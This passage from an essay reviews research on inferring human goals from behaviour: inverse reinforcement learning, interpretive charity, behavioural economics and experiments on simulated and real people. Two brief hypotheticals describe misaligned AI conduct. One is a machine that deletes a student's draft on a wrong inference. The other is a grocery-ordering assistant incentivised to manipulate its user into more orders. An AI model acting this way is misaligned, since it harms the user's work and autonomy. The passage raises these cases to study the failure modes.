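- a guarantee that the agent always chooses its actions by running the second part on the first.

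The scanner returns the first part as the agent's reward function if it finds all three, and a reward of zero otherwise. It might be a few hundred lines long even if the reward function it finds is millions of lines long. Its short length is compatible with the conjecture that a reasonable account of a person contains much more information than the person's policy, because the scanner takes the extra information from the code.

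No scanner could recognise these parts in every possible program, and this one would return zero on a human brain. Armstrong hopes for a more complicated version designed only for people, which could use everything known about how people think. The three conditions also don't determine the sign of the reward. A satnav that stores a travel time for each route and picks the lowest would meet all of them, but the scanner would report that its goal is long journeys. Preventing this would require another condition, that the second part favours higher numbers.

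The names in a program's code can also mislead. The second poker program seems to be playing to lose because its programmer labelled one of its numbers as the chance of winning. The code shows only that this number falls when Bob looks confident. If Alice thinks that Bob looks confident when he is bluffing, a low number means that he has a weak hand, and the same program is calling to win.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* argues that how a part of Alice's mind connects to the world can determine what it means. If a number in her mind moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, it is probably an estimate of who will win. The word game Codenames provides a harder case. Bob gives the clue "aquatic" to make Alice choose "dolphin", but her map of his word associations puts "New York" closest to the clue, and each round of feedback makes the map worse. On that evidence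 alone, she might be trying to lose. Armstrong would say she is trying to win if the map belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him.

This answer assumes that Alice's mind mostly works, so that her beliefs about Bob tend to be accurate and her estimates tend to reflect the cards. Philosophers call such assumptions principles of charity.

### Interpretive charity

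Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a stranger called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis proposes six principles for doing so. Two of them govern beliefs and desires:

- Under the rationalisation principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
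- Under the principle of charity, he should believe and desire what he ought to, which for practical purposes means what the interpreter would in his place.

Lewis took the idea of charity from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson's interpreter tries to find the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson was mainly concerned with language. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, his interpreter first uses people's choices to work out which sentences they hold true, then assigns meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible.

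Lewis thought that charity should also allow for understandable errors. In his improved version, Karl and the interpreter share basic values and learn from evidence in the same way, but they have lived different lives and hold different beliefs. The match is only approximate, because upbringing can change values too. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

The two principles rule out the strangest explanations of Ana's behaviour. If she always did what she liked least, or wanted nothing, her desires would give her no reason to act as she does. Charity counts against the explanation that she wanted to drop every plate she dropped, since few interpreters would want that. It is harder to explain why she eats the crisps. On a strict reading of the rationalisation principle, she prefers them, but an interpreter who would rather eat fruit has some reason to call eating them a lapse.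 Lewis asks only that an interpretation fit the principles "more or less", which allows for lapses, but he gives no rule for recognising them.

For Lewis, these principles are common-sense platitudes that help to define what beliefs and desires are. A state that did not roughly fit them would not count as a desire. If Lewis is right, "wants" has no clear meaning for an observer who drops all normative assumptions, so dropping them does not make the question of what Ana wants more neutral. This is the best reason to think we need such assumptions to understand anyone, but it does not show that the platitudes are precise enough to program into a machine.

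Lewis was also confident that the principles would leave little room for different interpretations. The confused desires of a compulsive thief might have no single correct interpretation. But if someone proved that two different interpretations fitted every known principle perfectly, he would conclude that some principles were still missing. He called this a credo and gave no proof of it.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the credo has not held up for interpreters who rely on decision theory, as Davidson and Lewis did. In the version Davidson and Lewis used, a person's preferences determine only the product of probability and desirability. If Karla hopes for a successful career, for example, her preferences cannot show whether she thinks a successful career plus snow in London is more likely than one plus snow in Copenhagen. The ambiguity resembles the one between β and the strength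 of Ana's preference. Other versions of decision theory avoid it, but they require either more consistency than real people have or information that the interpreter could not get from physical facts alone.

They argue against the claim that physical facts settle everything about the mind. A machine could help Karla even if that claim is false, for example by asking her about the snow. Their other complaint, that charity depends on who is being charitable, matters more for AI. Three interpreters with different values would give three different accounts of Karla, so a machine's account of her would depend partly on the values of whoever wrote its principles.

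*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends a less personal form of charity, which assumes that people use their limited time and attention sensibly (resource rationality). Habits then make sense because they reduce planning, and Ana may grab the nearest snack because it isn't worth thinking about snacks every evening. Choices made after long thought count for more. The paper suggests that this assumption may avoid the trouble with simplicity, because it leads researchers to look for explanations in which people have reasons. Mindermann and Armstrong considered the idea in 2018, judged it extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second point applies only if researchers explain biases as good solutions to ancestral problems. They could instead ask what a person with limited attention would do today.

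### Economists on mistaken choices

Economists traditionally took people's choices as the measure of what is good for them. Evidence of systematic mistakes made this hard to defend, and behavioural economists looked for ways to keep most of the method while discounting the mistakes.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that choices can reveal mistakes if the economist makes some assumption about what people care about. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and someone would rather win £10 if the next toss is tails than £11 if it is heads. If this person cares only about the money, the choice reveals a false belief that tails is now more likely. Without that assumption, the person might just enjoy betting on tails.

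Bernheim and Rangel try to assume less in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Ana takes crisps when the bag is beside the sofa and fruit when the bag is on the high shelf. By this test, neither snack is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel call the bag's position an ancillary condition, meaning a circumstance that affects the choice but should not affect what is good for the person. An economist with evidence that Ana chooses badly when the bag is beside the sofa may discard those choices, and the remaining ones favour fruit.

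Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* that many behavioural economists wrongly treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what the inner agent would choose. Psychologists have not found such an agent, and good reasoning does not guarantee that preferences stay the same in every setting. For example, Ana may want crisps more when she can see them, without having made any error of logic or fact. If so, removing her errors would not reveal a fixed taste in snacks.

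In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to every attempt to clean up preferences. They argue that someone has to decide which conditions are ancillary or what counts as being fully informed, and that the preferences themselves don't settle these questions. The economists' debate thus leads to much the same conclusion as Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. It also shows that the judgements can be fairly modest, since we don't need a theory of the good life to treat the position of a bag of crisps as irrelevant.

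### Whether there is a reward function to find

The argument so far assumes that Ana has a true reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives several reasons to doubt this, some stronger than others.

A reward for each state and action cannot easily express wishes about a stretch of time, such as the wish to keep a promise. This problem is more practical than fundamental, since the state can record what the person promised.

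Incommensurable values are a deeper problem. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 a year in the second country would make it the better choice, but many people would still be undecided. No reward function can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A machine that recorded a tie would treat the £100 as decisive, and might steer people towards a life they had not chosen. The paper cites experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

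Instead of scoring options with a single number, researchers can use several, one for each value, and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, argues that this only postpones the problem. A system that moderates online content has to remove a post or leave it up, so it must weigh free expression against safety, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks asking does not scale. This seems too pessimistic if most decisions are easy and the system refers only the hard ones, but nobody knows how common the hard ones would be for a very capable machine. The argument also depends on Berlin being right that some values have no common measure, which philosophers dispute.

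Preferences also come from reasons, which a ranking omits. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts a career ahead of relationships has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Reasons matter most in new situations. A person who values honesty because it makes trust possible can work out what honesty requires in a case that no past choice covers.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore models a decision in three steps: a person judges the options by several separate standards, combines those judgements where possible, and then acts. This is probably closer to how people decide, but it makes inference harder because an observer must recover three unknown steps from the same behaviour. Since decisions alone may not contain enough information, the paper suggests using what language models have learned from human writing.

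The most radical doubt is that people may form their preferences as they choose. A commenter on the poker example suggested that if Alice wins Bob, she may decide afterwards that he was what she wanted. She may then have had no definite goal when she called. If so, a machine that offers people options would help create the preferences it was meant to discover, and could make its predictions come true.

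Alignment researchers have mostly not taken up these issues. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values and never define values. They collected the papers by following citations from four well-known works on training AI systems, most of which rely on human feedback, so the sample probably leans towards research that uses preferences.

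### Approximate accounts for bounded tasks

A reward function can still be a useful approximation. Despite its criticisms, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another within a single context. For example, a passenger who could never rank liberty against security can still say how many extra minutes a quieter route is worth. Spizzirri also grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a monitored tool with a narrow task. On Spizzirri's account, the danger begins when a specification stops responding to the people it affects, and it grows as the system becomes more capable and changes the world around it.

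Combining many narrow tasks in one assistant can give it a new incentive to influence which tasks its user requests. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 10 for each grocery order it completes and 2 for each week it helps Ana keep to a budget. If it maximises the total, it has a reason to talk her into more grocery orders. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the assistant should compare outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of tasks, so that it has no preference about which task comes next. The paper says it is unclear how to build this at scale.

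Even a narrow task requires some normative assumptions. A shopping assistant has to decide whether Ana is making a mistake when she eats crisps. The stakes are low, and if it buys fruit when she wanted crisps, she can complain and it can buy crisps the following week. But her complaint is also behaviour, and a tempted Ana might complain whenever there are no crisps in the house. Her corrections will improve the assistant's account of her only if temptation affects them less than it affects her evening choices, perhaps because she makes them on a Sunday morning while planning the week's meals.

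## Experiments with simulated people whose true goals are known

An assistant that buys Ana's snacks can never check its account of her against her true reward function, and neither can a scientist who studies her. *Human irrationality* explains why researchers can't solve this by asking volunteers to write down what they want, watching them act, and testing whether a method recovers the written answers. Writing an answer is also behaviour, and biases may affect it. Researchers who were wrong about those biases could mark a false inference as correct and never find out. People also have several biases at once, including some that nobody has identified, so researchers can't recruit a group whose only bias is short-sightedness.

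Simulation avoids both problems. A programmer writes a reward function, picks a planner with a particular bias and computes the resulting behaviour. The IRL method is given only the behaviour, and the programmer can compare the reward function it infers with the original. But a simulated person has only the biases that somebody thought to program, usually one at a time and in a small artificial world. Such experiments can show that a method fails even under easy conditions, or that certain assumptions are enough to recover the reward function when they are true, but not that those assumptions are true of people.

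### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn a person's biases from data instead of having people specify them. In one of their examples, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A method that assumed a bias toward short-term rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

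The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Moves sometimes went in an unintended direction. One agent was optimal and five were biased. Two of the biased agents discounted the future hyperbolically. The naive one set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a detour to avoid it. An overconfident agent underestimated the risk of moving in an unintended direction, an underconfident one overestimated it, and a myopic one could not see distant rewards. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, making 12 agents in all.

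The researchers used a value iteration network to learn the planner. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy, starts with a rough value for every square and repeatedly updates each value from the neighbouring squares, so information about a reward spreads outwards one square per round. The network has the same structure, but training can change the numbers used in the updates, which lets it imitate, for example, a planner that misjudges risks. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training makes many small adjustments that bring this policy closer to the observed one. The researchers could adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

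The score for each inferred reward function was the true reward earned by the best policy for it, as a percentage of the maximum. When the only assumption was that a person uses the same planner on every grid, the score was 2.6 per cent if the network adjusted the planner and rewards together, and −3.9 per cent if it alternated between them. Random reward functions would have done about as well.

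Yet the version that scored 2.6 per cent predicted behaviour best. On new grids, with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's actions, while no method that made a further assumption predicted more than 64 per cent. It was also the best at predicting the five biased agents without noise. Anyone who chose a method by how well it predicted behaviour, even in unfamiliar surroundings, would have picked one with a worthless reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem allows for this outcome, and ordinary training produced it here. The network included a mild penalty on large weights, and neural networks already tend to favour simple functions, but neither prevented it. The result comes from only one small network, though it fits Shah's suspicion that regularisation would not get around the theorem.

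Shah and colleagues then tried two further assumptions. The first was that the person's true rewards are known for some tasks. The machine learned the planner from the person's behaviour and true rewards on 7,000 grids, then used that planner to infer the rewards on 1,000 more.

The second assumption was that the person is close to optimal, with no rewards known. The researchers trained the network to imitate a perfect planner on 7,000 simulated grids, then let it adjust the planner and rewards together to fit the biased person's behaviour on 8,000 others. A network that starts from perfect planning should end up at a similar planner rather than one that seeks the worst outcome, but nothing guarantees this. Filan pointed out to Shah that the strength of the assumption depends on incidental settings, such as the length of training. Shah replied that this had been the first approach to come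 to mind, and that a penalty for moving away from the perfect planner would be easier to control.

For comparison, the researchers trained one network to plan optimally and another to be Boltzmann-rational, then inferred rewards without adapting either to the person. The table gives average scores for the six agents without noise, the six with noise, and all 12.

| How the machine models the person | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
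|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no further assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learned planner, rewards known on 7,000 grids | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Exact planning, with no attempt to learn biases | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

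The planner that started as optimal roughly matched the better of the two fixed networks in each group, without being told which group the person belonged to. Knowing some of the rewards raised the overall score by only about three points, much less than Shah had expected. All of that gain came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for which known rewards scored 98.5 and 98.8 per cent and the assumption of near-optimality scored 75.8 and 77.0 per cent. The naive discounter is the agent most like Ana, because a nearby reward draws it away from a better one. The assumption of near-optimality therefore did worst in one of the cases where correcting for bias would be most useful.

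The last row of the table shows how much the network itself lowered the scores. For that row, the researchers replaced it with an exact version of value iteration, softened slightly so that they could still infer rewards by small adjustments. For the optimal agent, the score was 98.1 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent for the planner that started from optimal and 86.9 per cent for the one that used known rewards. Across the agents without noise, exact planning beat both learned planners by about nine points, even though it ignored the biases that five of the six agents had. Shah told Filan that the network was probably too shallow to represent perfect planning. It ran only ten rounds of updates, so a reward much more than ten squares away had no effect on its plans.

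Exact planning failed when the agents were noisy, presumably because it treated their random steps as deliberate. An exact Boltzmann planner is the obvious remedy, but Shah and colleagues report no score for one. They deliberately used the same imperfect kind of network for every method they compared, and Shah acknowledged in the interview that someone who simply assumed Boltzmann rationality would do better without the network. An exact planner built on that older assumption might therefore have beaten both learned planners.

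The test was also forgiving. Shah explained to Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, since a good policy goes there and stays. Most of the biased agents eventually reached that square, so a method that ignored their biases could do very well. A test that required the machine to weigh several goods against each other would have been harder.

### When a bias makes goals easier to infer

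The network planned too badly for these results to show how much a good model of a bias would help. *Human irrationality* measures this by giving the observer the person's exact planner. The problems had ten states and two actions, small enough for an exact Bayesian calculation over 64 candidate reward functions. The researchers measured log loss (lower is better), which is −log P, where P is the probability the observer finally assigns to the true reward function.

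After 30 steps of behaviour, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative about the simulated person's goals than perfect rationality. The researchers had expected perfect rationality to be the most informative. Strong optimism, meaning a tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes, helped the observer most, followed by a tendency to treat all the possible outcomes of an action as about equally likely, and then by Boltzmann noise. However, many bias settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

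Biases can help because a rational agent often behaves identically under very different reward functions. A perfectly rational Ana takes crisps every evening whether she prefers them by 1 or by 3. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes them on 73 per cent of evenings in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so the frequency of her lapses shows how strong her preference is. The paper proves that in some problems a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function completely, while rational behaviour carries no information about it.

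A driving simulation gave a similar result. The driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars without losing speed, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. The observer's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 that comes from giving all four weights equal probability. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough. The log loss fell to 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true weight a probability of about 50 per cent instead of 25. The paper suggests teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though for driving this would be safer in a simulator.

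These gains depend on the observer knowing the agent's planner. Assuming Boltzmann rationality regardless of the agent's actual bias did far more harm than changing from one bias to another, and could leave the observer with a worse estimate of the reward than it had before seeing any behaviour. In one grid, a myopic agent walks to a small reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality takes this as evidence that the distant reward is not much better than the near one.

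An imperfect model of the bias can still help. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an observer who confused two kinds of myopia, a sharp limit on how far ahead the agent looks and a steep discount on later rewards. This agrees with the simulations by Hong and colleagues, in which the errors shrank as the model improved. But the observer needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

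Ignoring a bias was very harmful here, while exact planning without any model of bias scored between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent on Shah and colleagues' noise-free agents, but the two scores measure different things. Log loss rises when a method is confident in a wrong reward function, even if the resulting plan is good, whereas the percentage of reward earned falls only when the plan is bad. The percentage is the relevant measure for a machine that has to find the best square on a familiar grid, but log loss gives better warning of problems if the machine will apply the inferred values in situations its user never faced.

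### Learning directly from known rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, which they have since revised, do without a planner altogether. Like the first method of Shah and colleagues, theirs needs a collection of tasks in which both the behaviour and the true rewards are known. But where Shah and colleagues learned how rewards lead to behaviour and then worked backwards, the new method trains a network to go straight from behaviour to rewards. One part of the network, f, condenses the observed behaviour T into a short numerical summary. Another part, g, uses the summary to predict the reward in any state s. Training minimises the average of

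(g(s, f(T)) − R(s))²

over the tasks and labelled states. The behaviour need not be an attempt to reach the goal. A gesture towards it will do, provided the training data contains similar gestures.

Their main theorem concerns the limit of unlimited training data. The inferred reward for each state approaches E[R(s) | T], the average true reward among all the training cases that would show the same behaviour. The best policy for this average is also the best policy for someone who is still uncertain about the rewards, because the expected total is the total of the expectations:

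E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗE[R(sₜ)].

Small errors in the inferred reward do limited harm. If the inferred reward is within δ of that average in every state, the resulting policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

Some of the conditions are technical. The rewards must vary continuously from state to state, their discounted total must be bounded, and the network must be able to represent the right answer without its output changing arbitrarily sharply. Training must find the best possible fit, which nobody can guarantee for a real neural network, and the labelled states must cover every state the machine might reach. The most important condition for people is that the behaviour the machine interprets later comes from the same distribution as the behaviour it trained on.

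Under the theorem, the machine makes the best available guess, which may still be wrong for a particular person. Suppose the training data contains many people who take crisps on 8 evenings out of 10. Three-quarters of them are tempted and prefer fruit by 0.61, while the rest prefer crisps by 1.39. The average preference for crisps is 0.25 × 1.39 − 0.75 × 0.61, or about −0.11, so the machine buys fruit for everyone who behaves like this, including the quarter who would rather have crisps. No method could do better from the same behaviour. The machine learns from the labels how common each planner is among people who act this way, which Mindermann and Armstrong showed it cannot learn from behaviour alone.

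Schwarzer and colleagues reran the grid benchmark with 5,000 grids for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Their network took the person's whole policy as input and returned a map of rewards. For all 12 agents, it scored close to the maximum and matched or beat the older method with known rewards. The behaviour evidently contained almost everything needed to find a good policy. They conjecture that the older method fell short because it had to learn an approximate planner first and then search backwards through it.

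They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks, each with up to 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with rewards. The score was 0 if the hand or the object stayed as far from the goal as it began, and 1 if it was at the goal throughout. In one experiment the arm had to pick up an object and put it at a destination, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the destination and never touched the object. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three standard methods of learning from demonstrations scored zero or below.

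In another set of demonstrations, relevant to the sign-flipped explanation, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. A method that assumed roughly optimal behaviour would have sent the arm the wrong way. The new method scored 0.93 on the reaching task, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards. Systematic mistakes of this kind do no harm as long as each goal produces distinct behaviour and the training data shows which behaviour goes with which goal. Random mistakes were worse because they destroy information.

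The method needs many labels for harder tasks. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each, it scored 0.50 on reaching and 0.02 on picking up and placing. Its failures came mostly from gaps in the labelled states, where the network sometimes wrongly predicted a high reward and the policy learned to pursue it.

A variant that predicted the goal's position instead of a reward function needed less data. With 80 training tasks it scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.76 on picking up and placing, whereas the reward version reached 0.81 and 0.50 even with 10,000 labelled states per task. A small error in the predicted position moves the arm slightly off target, whereas one in a reward function can create a false peak for the policy to exploit. The goal version works only if the researcher already knows that the task amounts to reaching a position, and few human wishes can be described so simply.

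### Where known rewards could come from

The impossibility theorem was a real obstacle in these experiments, but the experimenters could overcome it without describing the agents' bias, by assuming either that the agents planned near-optimally or that some of their rewards were known. Both assumptions were true by design, because the experimenters had built the biased agents by altering one part of an optimal planning algorithm and had written the rewards themselves.

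The assumption that people act near-optimally needs no labels, so it is easier to carry over from simulated people to real ones. But it is least plausible for hard decisions, such as how to save for retirement, where people would benefit most from a machine that could infer their goals despite their mistakes.

Known rewards are harder to find, and Shah called that version of the experiment "unrealistic in practice". Sometimes part of a reward is obvious. Schwarzer and colleagues mention earlier work that used the fact that people do not want to hit obstacles to estimate their driving skill. Filan suggested paying volunteers in lottery tickets. If Ana wants the prize, and her expected benefit is her chance of winning multiplied by the prize's value to her, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to her as one. A researcher who pays her in tickets would then know her reward function for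 the experiment, apart from its scale, and could study how she falls short of maximising it.

This treats any other way of weighing chances as a mistake. That is itself a normative assumption, and the Allais paradox puts it in doubt. The researcher also has to assume that Ana cares only about the tickets, not about finishing early or pleasing the experimenter.

Even with perfect labels for a lottery game, the machine would have to apply what it learned there to the rest of Ana's life. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Ana may be careful with lottery tickets and careless on the sofa, and no amount of lottery data would reveal the difference, so the machine would need labels from her snacking too. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating rewards from occasional ratings,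 stated preferences or facial expressions, and describe this as an important open problem. Each signal needs its own account of how it relates to what a person wants. Ana may smile at the first handful of crisps and regret the bag an hour later, so somebody has to decide which reaction should count as the label.

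## Evidence from real people, in the laboratory and in everyday records

Real people's reward functions are unknown, so researchers usually check an inferred reward function by testing how well it and the assumed planner together predict more of the same person's behaviour. A few have compared their inferences with other people's judgements, and some economists have compared forecasts with what people did when their circumstances changed.

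### Interpreting behaviour as people do

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from the person's behaviour. Their standard was people's everyday skill at understanding one another, so they showed volunteers the same behaviour and compared the volunteers' conclusions with the program's.

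The behaviour was a fictional person's walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one walk, the person takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into the second doughnut branch on the way. Someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to the first branch, which was nearer. In another, the person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second branch.

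The program compares many possible descriptions of the person, each specifying the rewards at each place, the person's beliefs about which places are open, how noisy the choices are, and whether the person discounts the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter can be naive or sophisticated, as in Shah and colleagues' simulations. The program starts by treating all values within set limits as equally probable, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to descriptions that make the observed walk likely.

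An inconsistent walk can reveal a lot about a person's preferences. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6, and the person is a naive discounter who gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). The nearer branch is 3 steps from the start, so a doughnut there is initially worth 6/4 = 1.5. The café's reward comes after 7 steps and has a weight of 1/8, so the person sets out for the café only if its reward is above 12. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut counts in full, while the café's reward is still 3 steps away and has a weight of 1/4, so the person gives in only if that reward is below 24. The person therefore values the café more than twice as much as a doughnut, even though the walk ended with a doughnut.

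In the first experiment, 120 volunteers each saw one of the two walks. They had already seen the person go to the café twice, and they knew that the person was well informed about the restaurants. Of four possible explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second.

Another 71 volunteers saw a walk without any history and wrote their own explanations. This time, the person walking might be misinformed. The volunteers mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer branch was open, or simple preferences, such as liking the second branch better. The program also scored these three explanations highest, but it put temptation below the other two because, as in the example above, temptation explains the walk only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

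A further 50 volunteers saw three walks, two of which ended with doughnuts and one at the café, and judged whether the person preferred doughnuts or the café. A version of the program that ignored inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The full version gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the volunteers chose the café. That is 27 people out of 50, which is hard to distinguish from an even split, though Evans and colleagues call it a majority. The result still suggests that many of the volunteers did more than count meals. The program favoured the café more strongly when its prior gave a lower probability to very noisy choices.

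These results support Armstrong's suggestion that a machine could use the assumptions people already make about one another, since a short program reproduced several of them. They do not show that the assumptions are correct, because the walker was fictional and had no true preferences, so the program's inferences could be compared only with the volunteers' judgements. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

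### Players who look a few steps ahead

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied people playing two computer games. In one, 52 players had 30 seconds to get a pedestrian across a road with traffic. In the other, 47 players drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every car before running out of fuel.

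Standard IRL assumes that players take all future rewards into account. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people planned only a limited way ahead, and less far when pressed for time. Their method therefore combines one reward function with several planners. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for anything later. In the driving game, the planners' horizons ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A neural network weights the planners according to the state of the game, so a player's modeled foresight can change during play.

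The researchers kept 8 of the 40 crossing maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. The table gives the percentage of players' actions that each method predicted in these tests.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| IRL with one limited depth | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| IRL with several depths, in a fixed mix for each episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
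| IRL with several depths, in a mix that depends on the state | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| A simple rule based on the time to a collision | 48.5 | 79.4 |
| Direct imitation without a reward function | 68.9 | 79.4 |

A more realistic planner clearly improved IRL's predictions. But direct imitation predicted the players' actions even better, and in the driving game the simple rule did as well as imitation. When the trained models played the games, the new method matched the players' success rates slightly better than imitation did.

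The new method's reward function was close to the one standard IRL inferred, with a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game. Repeated runs of the new method agreed with each other only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the planners, and the better predictions are little evidence that the reward function is right. In the crossing game, for example, both reward functions assigned a higher reward to moving forward than to standing still in all ten situations compared, yet players stood still more often in six of them. The players may have wanted to move but waited because they could foresee a collision. A less far-sighted planner could explain the same waiting if it were paired with a reward function under which players liked standing still near cars.

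Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire responses. Anxious players' foresight tended to vary less between situations, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the players' scores. In the driving game, more impulsive players lengthened their foresight more when there was a car ahead. The correlation was 0.42 after the same adjustment, but this measure of foresight varied a lot between training runs. Such comparisons are worth making because they provide evidence that behaviour in the games cannot. So far that evidence is weak, and it concerns the planner, not the reward function.

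### A hundred million journeys

The Google Maps project applied IRL to everyday behaviour on a far larger scale, using 110 million trips. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that the reported 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality refers to the route match rate, the percentage of recorded trips that exactly followed the route the system would have suggested.

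*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared IRL with a baseline system that suggested the fastest route, with hand-set penalties for such things as U-turns and unpaved roads. The baseline's suggestions exactly matched 42.8 per cent of car trips worldwide, and IRL raised this to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For scooters and other two-wheelers, the match rate rose from about 45 to 56 per cent in nine test cities, a relative gain of 24 per cent. Exact matches are hard to achieve because the average car trip had about 100 road segments. On a less strict measure, the average overlap between the suggested and actual routes rose from 69 to 72 per cent for cars worldwide.

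Routes suit IRL unusually well. The observer has a map, so there is little doubt about where each turn leads. A system that learned actions directly would need separate instructions for each destination, but a reward function can give each road segment a value that stays the same wherever the driver is going. Google can therefore calculate these values once, store them and use a fast search to find the best route between any two places.

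But many of these learned rewards are not preferences in the ordinary sense. In the test cities, the baseline matched 42.7 per cent of car trips. Learned weights on features such as distance and road type raised this to 45.5 per cent, while a separate reward for every road segment raised it to 49.3 per cent. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked one road as private because it had a gate, which was almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so IRL gave it a large positive reward that compensated for the map's error.

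This correction works well while the gate stays open. If the owner began to lock it, the large reward would keep drawing routes towards it until Google retrained the system. Rewards for individual streets in Nottingham are also useless in any other city, so the most accurate version in Google Maps loses much of the ability to transfer between places that first made IRL attractive. The researchers also found that models trained in one region did worse in others, apparently because drivers' preferences vary by region.

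The match rate has two further limits as a measure of what drivers want. Google recorded the trips while people were using the app's navigation, so some drivers were presumably just following its directions. A suggestion also counts as wrong if it is better than the route the driver took, so the match rate cannot show whether IRL helps people do better than they would on their own, which was the main reason for inferring goals instead of copying behaviour. Barnes mentions improvements for users in live trials but gives no figures. The researchers acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer, because some recorded routes are poor.

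### Putting names to values

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, tried to explain people's choices using values they might recognise as their own. The data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each said which route they preferred in nine pairs. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort.

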